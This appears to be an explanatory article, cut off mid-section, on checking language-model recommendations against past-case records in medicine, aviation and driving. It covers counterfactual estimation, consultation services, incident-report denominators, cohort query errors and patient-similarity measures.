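# Checking language-model recommendations against past cases in safety-critical decisions

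## The idea of checking a model's advice against past cases

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary prose. Doctors now ask these programs what to do for a patient, and engineers ask them how to restore a failing system. A historical check compares the action the model recommends with what happened in similar past cases, before anyone acts on the recommendation. Such checks can be used wherever a mistake can injure or kill and records of past cases exist. Medical records are the most complete, so most of what researchers know about these checks comes from medicine.

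Celi, Zimolzak and Stone (2014), in *Dynamic Clinical Data Mining*, describe an intensive-care patient with two mechanical heart valves who was recovering from a heart infection and brain abscesses. Clots tend to form on mechanical valves, so patients with them normally take an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, but the drug also makes bleeding in the brain more dangerous. The team consulted local experts and the literature, found only general recommendations, and cautiously restarted the drug. Four days later, one of the abscesses bled massively and the patient needed emergency surgery on the skull.

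No language model took part in that decision. Suppose one had, and had recommended exactly what the team did. Restarting the anticoagulant would then be the proposed action, meaning the specific intervention the model recommends for the case at hand. The hospital's stored records are the case base. Each case in it has its circumstances, the action someone took, and the outcome, which is whatever happened afterwards. An outcome differs from a recorded decision, the choice an earlier doctor made, which may have been right or wrong. (Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, make the same distinction for refund and warranty claims, where nobody's safety is at stake.)

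The haemorrhage does not prove that restarting the drug was a mistake. Without it, a clot might have formed on a valve and killed the patient. What would have happened under another action is the counterfactual, and *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) phrases it as the question "What if I had done ... ?" No record answers that question for the patient concerned. A check has to borrow the answer from other people. Write X for the patient's circumstances, Y(a) for the outcome if the doctor takes action a, and Y(b) for the outcome under the alternative b. The check is after

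E[Y(a) | X] − E[Y(b) | X],

the difference in average outcome between the two actions among people in those circumstances. The average recorded outcome, E[Y | X], is something else, because it blends whatever actions people happened to take. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gives an example from child welfare. Agencies investigate some reports about children and screen out others. The investigated children also receive services, which may change what happens to them, so a model that learns from the recorded outcomes can misjudge the danger of leaving a similar child alone.

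### The check in five steps

The closest thing to a working version of this check is a consultation service that ran at Stanford's hospitals from 2017 to 2019. *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* (Callahan, Gombar and colleagues, 2021) describes how doctors emailed questions and a team of four answered them from patient records. A check on a language model's advice would follow much the same steps, though the questions in this service came from doctors.

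1. State the action precisely. Nobody can look up "consider anticoagulation" in a database; a named drug, a dose, a starting time and an alternative are another matter. At Stanford a clinician interviewed the requesting doctor to fix the population, intervention, comparator, outcome and timeframe.
2. Retrieve comparable cases, meaning past cases alike in the features that affect the outcome, as they stood when the decision was made. The Stanford team could search the records of 3.1 million of its own patients, or insurance claims for 124 million and 53 million people. The claims held no laboratory results, so a question that turned on a test value had to make do with the smaller set.
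3. Estimate the outcome under the proposed action and under its alternative. The team matched patients who had received one treatment with similar patients who had received the other. Matching is meant to limit confounding, the mix-up of an action's effect with the reasons doctors had for choosing it.
4. Judge the uncertainty, from the number of cases and from what is known about the method's errors.
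5. Accept the proposed action, reject it, or refer it to a person who can look further. Referral is also the natural result of an abstention, when the check gives no verdict because its evidence is too weak.

The first step, defining the search, takes more work than it seems to. *It is time to learn from patients like mine* (Gombar, Callahan and colleagues, 2019) includes a request from a doctor who asked whether patients with a mildly raised result on a certain blood test go on to develop cancer. Before searching, the team had to choose a minimum age, numerical limits for two versions of the test, a 30-day window for a companion test, and the diagnosis codes that would count as cancer. The question was only about prognosis, so they did not also have to specify a treatment.

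Callahan and colleagues also tested how often their method finds effects that do not exist. They ran their usual analysis on drug-outcome pairs that two public reference lists mark as unrelated, and found an effect for 27 of 137 pairs (20%) from one list and 7 of 42 (17%) from the other. Chance alone should produce about 5% at the significance threshold they used. Mistakes in the reference lists may explain some of the excess, but it is safer to assume that the real uncertainty is considerably larger than the statistical uncertainty given in such a report.

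Consultation is also too slow for a team that must decide the same day. The median consultation took five days, at an estimated cost of about $550.

### Guidelines, literature, benchmarks and simulations

Hospitals already check advice against written guidelines, but advice can agree with guidelines and still be harmful. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet the panel found an actively harmful recommendation in 7.8%. The panel judged harm by reading the records, so the 7.8% is expert opinion, not a count of injured patients. Guidelines also don't cover every patient. Nigam Shah, a Stanford informatics researcher, told Goldman (2015), in *The promise of personalizing medical practice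 guidelines in real time*, that a guideline backed by trial evidence fits the patient being treated only about 4 percent of the time. Shah was promoting an alternative, and his figure is best treated as rough.

Retrieving literature also differs from checking advice against past cases. Software fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model, which draws on them to write an answer. In *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, researchers gave GPT-4, an older model, the new World Health Organization guidelines on hepatitis B, and its agreement with them on five written case descriptions rose from 51% to 91%. This result shows that the model followed the guidelines more closely, but the study did not measure patient outcomes. Zheng (2026), in *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records*, points out that software can rank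 documents but cannot divide them by outcome, as it can a group of patients. A doctor can also count the patients, split them by treatment and exclude those who do not belong.

A model's explanation of its recommendation is weaker support than a retrieved document. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a study of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, warns that readers can mistake such an explanation for evidence that the treatment helps.

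A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, measures how good a model is on average, whereas a historical check concerns one action for one patient. A benchmark's answer key can also be a problem, because medical AI research often treats human opinion as the truth during both training and testing, as Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position*. Among the general-purpose medical models they surveyed, only some small ones that learn from sequences of medical events rather than language had trained on treatments together with what followed. If that is right, a language model's own confidence in a treatment mostly reflects what people have written about it. *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares model advice with the decisions and survival recorded for 13,614 liver cancer patients, but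 it evaluates models across a registry and does not vet a recommendation before a doctor acts.

Simulation is the method most similar to the historical check. A simulator learns from records how patients change over time, then generates possible futures under different treatments. *Physiological World Models for Human State Transitions* (2026) cautions that, with observational data alone, these futures are scenarios and not counterfactual estimates. To treat them as estimates, researchers need stronger evidence and explicit assumptions about confounding and overlap (the condition that doctors used both treatments in comparable patients). A historical check needs the same assumptions, but has a modest advantage in that its result rests on real cases, which a sceptical doctor can read.

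### Where the idea comes from

Doctors wanted to consult earlier patients' cases systematically long before hospitals had electronic records. *Bringing cohort studies to the bedside* traces the practice to 1972, when clinicians at Veterans Administration hospitals built a computer library of 678 lung cancer patients to help them give new patients a prognosis. A registry of more than 3,000 heart patients followed in 1975.

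Computer scientists reached a similar procedure by studying how people remember. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a cycle of four steps: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise that solution if it fails, and retain the experience for next time. One of their examples is a drilling engineer who has been through two blow-outs, recognises the same pattern in new measurements, and avoids repeating an old mistake. The solution in this cycle normally comes from the retrieved case, whereas in a historical check it comes from the language model and the past cases are used to criticise it. Aamodt and Plaza mention this use only briefly. The bigger difference is in the revision step, which usually means trying the solution in the real world. When a failed trial could kill a patient, the solution has to be tested against outcomes that already exist.

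The best-known attempt to do this for a live decision dates from early 2010. A 13-year-old girl with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, came to the hospital with severe inflammation of the kidneys and pancreas. Her doctor, Jennifer Frankovich, feared a blood clot. An anticoagulant would lower that risk but make bleeding more likely during the kidney biopsy the girl needed. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford (2011), where she was treated, reports that Frankovich's colleagues thought the drug was probably unnecessary and had little evidence either way.

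Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland (2011), in *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era*, report that one clinician searched the records of 98 children with lupus in less than four hours. Ten had developed clots, including five of the eight with pancreatitis and seven of the 23 who had lost large amounts of protein in their urine for more than 60 days. The girl their team was treating received an anticoagulant within 24 hours of admission. She did not develop a clot, and the drug did not harm her.

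This story is weaker evidence that the idea works than it is usually taken to be. The search compared children with and without certain risk factors, not children with and without anticoagulants, so it estimated the risk of clotting but not how much the drug would help or how often it would cause a bleed. The search also found few cases, and its estimates were imprecise; the relative risk for long-lasting protein loss was 14.7, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 96. Frankovich and colleagues acknowledged that they "may never really know" whether they had chosen correctly. The girl did well on an anticoagulant and the patient with the heart valves did badly on one, but neither result settles whether the decision was right.

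Longhurst, Harrington and Shah (2014), in *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data*, proposed to make such searches routine. A doctor would press a button in the electronic record and see how similar patients had fared. The button was meant to help with decisions that lack trial evidence, and to identify the questions that most deserve a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Shah raised a worry when he spoke to Goldman: "What if you press the Green Button and nothing happens?" The more unusual the patient, the more records the search needs. Shah also described the output as "the outcomes of the best guesses of 100 of your colleagues". Those colleagues had reasons for choosing each treatment, and the reasons may explain the outcomes as much as the treatments do.

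By 2019, Gombar and colleagues judged that practice had advanced little since the Frankovich case. They doubted that software could turn incomplete and biased records into advice without the help of experts, so Stanford built a service staffed by experts rather than an automated tool.

### What has to be true

The argument for checking a model's advice against past cases is that people who act on the result will do less harm than people who follow the advice unchecked. This argument depends on seven premises.

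1. The action can be found in the records, in a form that a search can match.
2. The retrieved cases are comparable to the present one in the features that affect the outcome.
3. Earlier decision-makers tried the action often enough, and its alternative too.
4. The records contain the reasons for choosing it. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked very ill, and nobody wrote down how ill they looked, the drug will seem to do harm.
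5. The recorded outcome is the one that matters. Kaul and Khurshid recall that medical research once fixed on intermediate measures, such as the concentration of a substance in the blood, at the expense of results such as deaths from heart disease.
6. The future resembles the past, and the next hospital resembles the last one.
7. The verdict changes the decision, and changes it for the better.

If one premise fails, a strong case for another does not make up for it. For example, having ten thousand past cases does not help if they record the wrong outcome.

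Some failures are obvious because the doctor receives no answer. The team could not complete 17 of the first 100 requests to the Stanford service because the data were missing, too few patients qualified, nobody could define the group, or the question needed a study design the service did not support. Unrecorded reasons are more dangerous because the search still returns a number, which looks the same as a reliable one.

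The last premise has the least evidence. Ten of the 83 completed consultations changed patient care, but that count is based on what doctors said they would do when they discussed the report. Callahan and colleagues did not measure whether the patients fared better. Another 27 consultations led to no clear action. In the Kenyan clinics, where a language model gave the advice and nothing checked it against past cases, 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the final notes. A check would have to flag recommendations like those, and clinicians would have to heed the warning.

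## What different kinds of records can show

A check can only use existing records, and organisations record different things. Hospitals try to record every patient they treat. Other organisations record decisions but not their results, or hear only about cases that went wrong. Machines also log their own operation, whether or not anything notable happens.

| Record | What it contains | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
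|---|---|---|---|
| Register of all cases, such as hospital records or a disease registry | Circumstances, action and outcome for everyone treated | How often did people do well after this action, and after the alternative? | Whether the action caused the difference |
| File of decisions | Circumstances and action | What do people usually do in this situation? | Whether it worked |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Cases in which something went wrong, often with a narrative | How can this action go wrong? | How often it goes wrong |
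| Log of routine operation | Every flight, mile or machine-hour | How often do people take this action? | Why they took it, and often what followed |

Only a register has both of the averages that a historical check compares. Frankovich's search of the lupus records shows why the uneventful cases matter. Among the children with clots, more had long-lasting protein loss than pancreatitis, so a file containing only those children would make protein loss look like the greater danger. But pancreatitis was much rarer overall, and the full records show that 63% of the children who had it developed a clot, compared with about 30% of those with protein loss.

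### The missing denominator

Accident reports alone can't show how often an action goes wrong, because they don't record how many times people took it. Suppose 40 incident reports describe a particular manoeuvre going wrong. The failure rate is 1 in 100 if pilots flew it 4,000 times, but 1 in 10,000 if they flew it 400,000 times. The reports would be the same in both cases, so a language model couldn't work out the risk from them, even if it summarised them perfectly.

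Incomplete reporting adds a second unknown. Write N for the number of times pilots flew the manoeuvre, p for the chance of an incident each time, and r for the share of incidents that reach the file. The expected number of reports is R = N × p × r, so

p = R / (N × r).

If only one incident in ten reaches the file, the two risks above become one in 10 and one in 1,000. Comparing manoeuvre a with manoeuvre b is a little easier, because

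p(a) / p(b) = [R(a) / R(b)] × [N(b) / N(a)] × [r(b) / r(a)],

and the last factor disappears if pilots report both kinds of incident equally often. The middle factor remains, so a comparison still requires knowing how often pilots flew each one.

A rate also needs the right denominator. *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements* (2026) calculates rates for US airports with control towers by dividing runway incursions by take-offs and landings. In an incursion, an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. For incursions at crossings, the number of runway crossings would be a better denominator, but nobody records it. An airport whose layout forces aircraft to cross runways often may therefore look dangerous even if each crossing is as safe as elsewhere.

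California has a better denominator for self-driving cars, because companies there must report collisions within ten days and disclose their annual mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) finds that the number of incidents stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles fell. The paper attributes the incident numbers to more driving, not worsening safety. That may be right, but the decline in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274).

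For most systems, the public has no such figures. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting denominators from the organisations that operate a system, because public incident databases over-represent highly visible events. Aircraft operators have suitable logs, because aircraft record their own flights. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes a US archive that at one point held about 12,000 voluntary safety reports from business aviation and recordings of about 17,000 flights. To calculate a rate, an analyst needs reports and recordings that cover the same aircraft over the same period. Dividing the archive's two totals would imply, implausibly, that about seven flights in ten produce a safety report.

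### Voluntary reports in aviation

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to report incidents in which they believe safety suffered. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* counts 2,068,784 reports up to the end of 2023. Changes in the number of reports are not evidence that flying became safer or more dangerous. Monthly reports rose about 22-fold, from about 400 in the early days to 8,841 in 2023. The annual total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

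People's reasons for reporting affect what the file contains. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offers people who report within ten days limited immunity for many unintentional rule violations. A pilot therefore has more reason to report a manoeuvre that broke a rule than an equally dangerous one that was legal. If pilots respond to this incentive, r differs between the two manoeuvres and does not cancel out of the comparison. The FAA acknowledges that some people report to minimise their culpability, though it considers this increasingly rare. It also says that awareness of the system and motivation to report vary between groups. It concludes that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends".

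Unlike immunity, fear discourages people from reporting incidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites interviews in which pilots in Greece gave fear of blame and worry about their careers as reasons not to report. It also cites a study of US commercial aviation in which past accidents helped predict later voluntary reporting. A burst of reports about an action may therefore reflect a recent crash that made people more willing to report.

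NASA's analysts then select from the reports they receive. According to FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of submitted reports enter the database, and reports of accidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board instead. The database therefore lacks both crashes and uneventful flights, which is a serious problem for checking an emergency action. Reynard, who directed the system when he wrote *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, explains there that analysts code the "recovery" factors that kept an incident from becoming an accident. Suppose 100 reports credit a steep turn with avoiding a collision, but the same turn caused ten collisions. Those ten would be in another agency's files, so anyone who searched only the ASRS would find no case in which the turn failed. Accident files are also incomplete. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a count in which only 57% of 269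 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

The stories may also be inaccurate. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that NASA does not verify reports. For example, the FAA says that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in clear-air turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data.

People still calculate percentages from the reports. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, says that users commonly treat the data as statistically valid when they are not. Business Jet Traveler's *Nothing Mysterious About This Drone Report* repeats NASA's warning about a set of 50 drone reports, then reports that 50% concerned broken rules and 42% concerned near-collisions in the air. NASA screens reports for relevance to the topic and puts 50 in every such set, so the percentages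 describe a hand-picked selection, and readers can learn little from them about what usually goes wrong with drones.

Surveying more people does not necessarily produce reliable rates. NASA tried to measure rates directly by surveying pilots, but *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reports that reviewers advised against using the results to measure rates or trends.

The reports are good for explaining how incidents happen. Reynard argues that accident investigators can usually establish what happened but have more trouble with why, partly because the pilots are often dead. People who survive an incident can describe their confusion or fatigue, and he writes that more than 70% of the reports received by the time he wrote involved human error. If a language model recommends an action and five reports describe pilots who got into trouble doing the same thing in similar weather,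 a reviewer has good reason to look more closely but still doesn't know whether the alternative is safer.

In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) use language models to search for hazards. An analyst names an outcome, such as a declared emergency, and the model writes a scenario that could lead to it, with a list of contributing factors and a narrative. The analyst also receives the most similar real reports and a plausibility score.

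The score adds the fraction of a scenario's single factors that have appeared at least once with the outcome in past reports, the same fraction for pairs of factors, and so on for larger combinations. Suppose a scenario contains icing and a communication breakdown, and each has appeared in a report of an emergency, but never together. The score is 2/2 + 0/1 = 1, out of a possible 2. A factor or combination counts the same whether it has appeared once or a thousand times, and Mascia and colleagues stress that plausibility in this sense is different from probability.

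One study tested three small language models using 9,964 reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), holding back 1,993 for comparison. The preferred configuration produced invalid output in 13% of attempts, for example by describing the wrong outcome. Its lists of factors resembled real reports about as closely as lists from older algorithms that use no language model. When one of those algorithms chose the factors and the language model wrote only the narrative, none of the output was invalid. Resemblance to past reports is a reasonable test for a tool that helps analysts think of hazards, but it would be a poor test for a tool that checks live recommendations, because a scenario can closely resemble a real report and still be extremely rare.

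### Records of what drivers did

A file of decisions can show that a recommendation is unusual, and whether people have used both the proposed action and its alternative in similar situations. It cannot show that the usual choice is a good one, and some of the recorded decisions may be wrong.

The driving framework in *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (Gan, Dao and Zettsu, 2025) relies on records of this sort, even though every case in it is dangerous. The cases come from dashcam recordings of near-misses, each about 15 seconds long. Each case includes a risk type (such as a conflict with a pedestrian), a caption describing the scene, notes on the road and the other vehicle, the driver's evasive manoeuvre, and a justification for that manoeuvre.

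To find similar cases, the software converts the new scene's caption into a vector, a list of numbers that is close to the vectors of captions with similar meanings. It then retrieves the cases with the closest captions within the same risk type. The language model uses up to five of the retrieved cases as examples when it recommends one of eight manoeuvres, such as emergency braking while steering right, but the software doesn't test the recommendation against them.

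Gan and colleagues stored 900 cases and tested the system on another 100. They counted a recommendation as correct if it matched what the human driver had done, and they separately scored the wording of the model's explanations. Similar cases gave better results than randomly chosen ones. A single random case often made a model less accurate than no case, and one model, DeepSeek-R1, got worse as it received more examples, whether similar or random. With 100 test scenes, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small gaps between models could be due to chance. The strongest model also had little room to improve, because in an earlier test on all 1,000 scenes it matched the driver 93.7% of the time without seeing any past cases.

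The system copies past choices and does not estimate outcomes. Its case base contains only dangers that drivers escaped, so the outcome is the same in every case. A manoeuvre that works nine times in ten and one that works one time in ten would both appear only as successes. Matching the driver's choice does not measure safety either, since the driver may have had several ways out and taken the worst. Gan and colleagues intend the case base to grow as the system handles new situations and records the results. That could make it much more useful for checking, provided it also includes failures.

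### Pooled hospital records

Hospital records can include failures as well as successes, and hospitals now pool them. Cosmos is a database of de-identified patient records from hospitals and clinics that use software from the American company Epic. Epic says it covers 2,334 hospitals and 310 million patients. Advocate Health (2026), a health system that announced in February that it was adopting Cosmos, says the database includes diagnoses, medications, laboratory results and social circumstances. The laboratory results are an important addition because the Stanford consultation team did not have them for its largest searches.

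Best Care Choices for My Patient, a tool built on Cosmos, shows doctors how similar patients responded to the treatments they are considering. It covers roughly the second and third steps of a historical check, though the doctor, not a language model, proposes the treatments. Epic's *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022) describes a planned pilot that would begin with high blood pressure. By August 2026 the tool was live at nearly 60 organisations, compared with more than 300 health systems for Epic's AI-written patient summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

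Another Cosmos tool, Look-Alikes, puts a doctor with a puzzling case in touch with others who have seen similar patients. Their advice can be useful, but it is opinion rather than an estimate based on outcomes. Look-Alikes was used 25,000 times in the previous year, and the University of Ottawa included it in plans for a Canadian rollout that was due to start in November 2025.

Cosmos is large, but its outcome data may be incomplete. If a patient dies at home or next goes to a hospital outside the network, their record may show no bad outcome.

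Epic's deployment figures measure adoption, not whether the comparisons are accurate or patients benefit. Epic also lists 264 publications that used Cosmos data, but research can use that data without testing the tool. The one outside evaluation that Fierce Healthcare mentions is of Curiosity, a separate Epic model that predicts what is likely to happen to a patient. In a Yale study of 3,000 patients sent home from emergency departments after treatment for abdominal pain, Curiosity predicted hospital admissions after a return visit better than a conventional model did. This is encouraging for forecasting, but doctors cannot tell which treatment would be better from a forecast of what will happen under usual care. Testing Best Care Choices would require comparing its estimates with the results of randomised trials, or comparing the patients of doctors who use it with similar patients of doctors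 who do not.

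## Finding past cases that match the recommendation

Suppose a language model advises a doctor to "start a vasopressor early" for a patient. (Vasopressors raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.) Even if the hospital has a complete register of its patients, this advice, like "consider anticoagulation", is too vague to look up. Someone has to make it precise before anyone can search for similar past patients.

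### From advice to a searchable question

If someone defined the vasopressor question in the same parts that the Stanford team used for its requests, the result might look like this:

| Part | One possible definition | Why the choice matters |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with a suspected infection and a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg | A looser limit would bring in patients who would recover without the drug |
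| Action | A norepinephrine drip that starts within one hour | "Early" could also mean three hours, or six |
| Comparator | Fluids alone for the first three hours | The drug may do better against fluids than against another vasopressor |
| Outcome | Death within 28 days | The drug is meant to raise blood pressure, so using blood pressure as the outcome would flatter it |
| Start time | The first reading below 65 | Counting from admission would mix in hours when the patient was not yet in danger |

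Each definition is reasonable, but other reasonable definitions may give different results. The doctor therefore needs to see the definitions along with the result.

*CohortFlow* (2026) traces efforts to automate this translation back to Criteria2Query, a 2019 program that turned written eligibility criteria into database queries. The program's second version let people correct how it interpreted the criteria. *ProCARE* (2026) describes software that writes the study out in a fixed format, which a reviewer can inspect, before it generates any code.

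The system closest to the Stanford consultation service is ChatRWD, a product of the company Atropos Health. Gombar, who worked on the Stanford service, is at Atropos, and Shah sits on its board. Low, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*, describe four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the doctor's question as a population, intervention, comparator and outcome, and classifies the type of study it calls for.
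2. The software searches a library of phenotypes, which are ready-made definitions of patient groups, for the ones closest in meaning to each part of the question.
3. The software generates query code that selects the patients, and a separate statistics program compares them.
4. The software summarises the findings in prose.

The doctor can correct the question and the phenotypes before the study runs. A conventional program computes the estimates, so the language model can't make them up, but it can still cause the program to compare the wrong patients.

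Low and colleagues put 50 clinical questions to ChatRWD, to three general-purpose models of the time (ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to OpenEvidence, which answers from published literature. Nine physicians graded the answers. By majority vote, ChatRWD gave a relevant and evidence-based answer to 58% of the questions, OpenEvidence to 24%, and the general-purpose models to between 2% and 10%. On questions the literature had not addressed, ChatRWD scored 65% and OpenEvidence 9%. Where published studies did exist, the physicians considered OpenEvidence's answers good enough to act on 48% of the time, and ChatRWD's 37% of the time.

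These figures probably overstate ChatRWD's advantage. Its maker ran the study, and the physicians knew which system had written each answer. The study also used questions that ChatRWD could potentially answer, and excluded any about dose, route or duration and any that compared a treatment with no treatment. Neither of the anticoagulant decisions described earlier would have qualified, because in both the alternative was to withhold the drug. The general-purpose models in the study are also long out of date.

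Reviewers found errors in how ChatRWD had specified the study in 45% of its answers, and serious errors in 19%. Almost all of these errors came from poorly defined phenotypes. One study counted antibiotics as migraine drugs, and another counted arm operations as leg operations. A doctor who read only the final comparison would have had no reason to suspect either mistake.

The study appeared in a journal the following year as *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model, retrieval-augmented generation* (Low, Jackson and colleagues, 2025). The company, Atropos Health, still advertises results from the 50 questions on its product page, *ChatRWD*. In newer work, researchers tested other software on the same kind of task.

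### Searches that run but find the wrong patients

*Patient-Similarity Cohort Reasoning in Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on writing database queries to answer 633 expert-written questions about groups of similar patients in one health system's records. One question, for a doctor treating a woman of 81, asks how often women aged 76 to 86 returned to hospital within 30 days of a heart attack. The best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 74.7% on whether the results had the right format and fell within a plausible range, but only 42.7% on whether the query itself was right. The marking was strict, and another language model did it, but the gap suggests that a faulty query often returns a believable number.

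In a sample of GPT-5-mini's queries, Shen and colleagues attributed 54% of the errors to how the model defined or coded the patient group. It often replaced exact diagnosis codes with a keyword search, which included extra patients. When the researchers supplied validated codes and the expected columns, the model's score for results on the hardest questions rose from 70% to 77%.

Searching for a group is also harder than looking up one patient. In *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model Kimi-K2.5 answered 85% of questions about single patients correctly, but only 40% of questions about populations. Today's best models would presumably do better on both kinds of question.

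Better models may not be enough, though, because some of the necessary knowledge is specific to each institution. A hospital may record the times doctors order drugs in one table and the times nurses give them in another. If nurses start norepinephrine 40 minutes after the order, a search that uses order times will count some late starts as early ones without producing an error message.

In *VirtualTrialHarness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this local knowledge matters. They built synthetic hospital databases with competing tables, ambiguous times and, in one version, 1,024 tables. They gave the same language model different kinds of help, and in every case added one clarification before the final attempt, such as which table to use for the treatment. With only a description of the database, the system produced a fully correct set of patients in none of 144 attempts. When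 it could search a collection of written local procedures, it succeeded in 87 (60%). When the software chose the relevant procedure for each stage, it succeeded in 137 (95%).

Li and colleagues also adapted a rival system, HealthFlow, and ran it 48 times on the largest database. Its program ran successfully in 41 of those runs but was fully correct in only one. In 23 it found no patients, which any reviewer would notice. The other 17 are more worrying because their results were complete and readable but wrong. A hospital that wants to check a language model's advice this way would first need to write down how it records data, then have someone who knows the data inspect the patient group.

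### Measures of similarity

Once the question is fixed, the search needs a rule for deciding which past patients are comparable. Exact matching accepts a past case only if it has the same values as the present one on a chosen list of features. Doctors can follow this rule easily, and agreement on minor features cannot make up for a mismatch on an important one. But matches quickly become scarce as the list grows, since ten yes-or-no features already define 1,024 kinds of patient. Measurements also need cut-offs, and a cut-off at 65 would separate patients aged 64 and 65 while grouping the 65-year-old with someone aged 90.

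A distance lets near misses count. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Patient similarity analytics for explainable clinical risk prediction*, used records from a Singapore clinic that treats diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. They scaled each of 69 features to run from 0 to 1, and three clinicians gave each feature a weight between 1 and 10. The distance between patients A and B is

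d(A, B) = √[ Σ wᵢ² (aᵢ − bᵢ)² ],

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values for feature i, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights improved the predictions somewhat. They also had odd effects. In a mock consultation about a 40-year-old man with poorly controlled diabetes, one of the ten "most similar" patients was 59.

The match with a patient 19 years older probably resulted from how the features were weighted and scaled. Age had a weight of 5 and years with diabetes a weight of 10. The records went back only to 2009, so nobody's diabetes could appear to have lasted more than about six years. If ages in the clinic spanned 80 years, a 19-year age gap adds (5 × 19/80)² ≈ 1.4 to the sum, while one extra year of diabetes adds (10 × 1/6)² ≈ 2.8. The older patient's records showed five years of diabetes, but the actual duration could have been twenty.

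Missing values can create false similarity too. In the data Fang and colleagues used, 77% of patients had no result for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. They filled the gaps with a normal value, which was reasonable because most of those patients did not have diabetes and did not need the test. But in an emergency department, where doctors may skip a test for lack of time, filling in a normal value could make a very sick patient look healthy.

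Software can also learn the weights from the records. It adjusts them until patients with the same outcome lie close together and patients with different outcomes lie far apart. The general form is

D(xᵢ, xⱼ) = √[ (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ W Wᵀ (xᵢ − xⱼ) ],

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two patients' lists of features and W is the learned table of weights. The trouble is that a feature can be unimportant for predicting the outcome and still decide whether the drug is safe. For example, people who have had angioedema, a dangerous swelling of the face and throat, should not take lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. A past episode says little about whether someone's blood pressure will come under control. A distance trained to predict control would give it almost no weight, and would happily match a patient who must not have the drug with thousands who took it safely.

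A propensity score is the estimated chance that a patient with given circumstances receives the action, or e(x) = P(A = a | X = x). Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same score tends to even out the recorded differences between the groups, but the score leaves out any reason for treatment that nobody recorded. Patients with the same score can also be very different from each other. For example, a young patient in severe shock and an old one in mild shock might both have a 30% chance of receiving a vasopressor. The score is therefore more useful for making a fair comparison within a group than for finding the group.

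Text embeddings, the vectors that Gan and colleagues used to compare driving scenes, make it possible to search written notes without defining any features. However, they measure similarity in meaning, which can differ from medical similarity. Suppose two notes describe patients with mechanical heart valves and a recent heart infection, and differ only in that one reports a brain abscess and the other reports that there is none. Their vectors would probably be close, even though the abscess makes an anticoagulant far more dangerous. *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* lists this kind of mismatch among the failures of a system that retrieved text to answer patients' questions.

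*From reviews to real-time*, which describes literature searches in dentistry, explains that a keyword search can run alongside the embeddings to catch exact terms such as drug names. A keyword search would not help here, because both notes contain the words "brain abscess". A safer design would extract the abscess as a yes-or-no fact, require an exact match on it, and compare everything else by distance. This only works if someone knows in advance which facts are decisive, and perhaps nobody does for a new drug or a rare combination of illnesses.

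### Using only what was known at the time

A stored record includes information that the doctor could not have known when making the decision. Suppose a search for vasopressor cases keeps only patients whose discharge diagnosis was septic shock. It will exclude patients whose low blood pressure turned out to come from a heart attack, even though the doctor making the decision cannot yet rule out a heart attack in the current patient.

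*Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026), a guide to designing studies from existing records as if they were trials, requires eligibility, treatment and start time to all refer to the same decision. It lists using later information to decide who is eligible as a frequent mistake.

Sorting patients by treatments they received later is just as misleading. For example, a hospital might have 100 patients and a drug that does nothing. Ten patients die before doctors can start the drug. Doctors treat 45 of the other 90, and nine patients die in each half, so both halves have a death rate of 20%. If the search counts the ten early deaths as untreated, the untreated group has 19 deaths among 55 patients, or 35%, and the drug appears to save lives. Researchers call this immortal time bias, because patients had to survive long enough to enter the treated group.

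### How many neighbours to use

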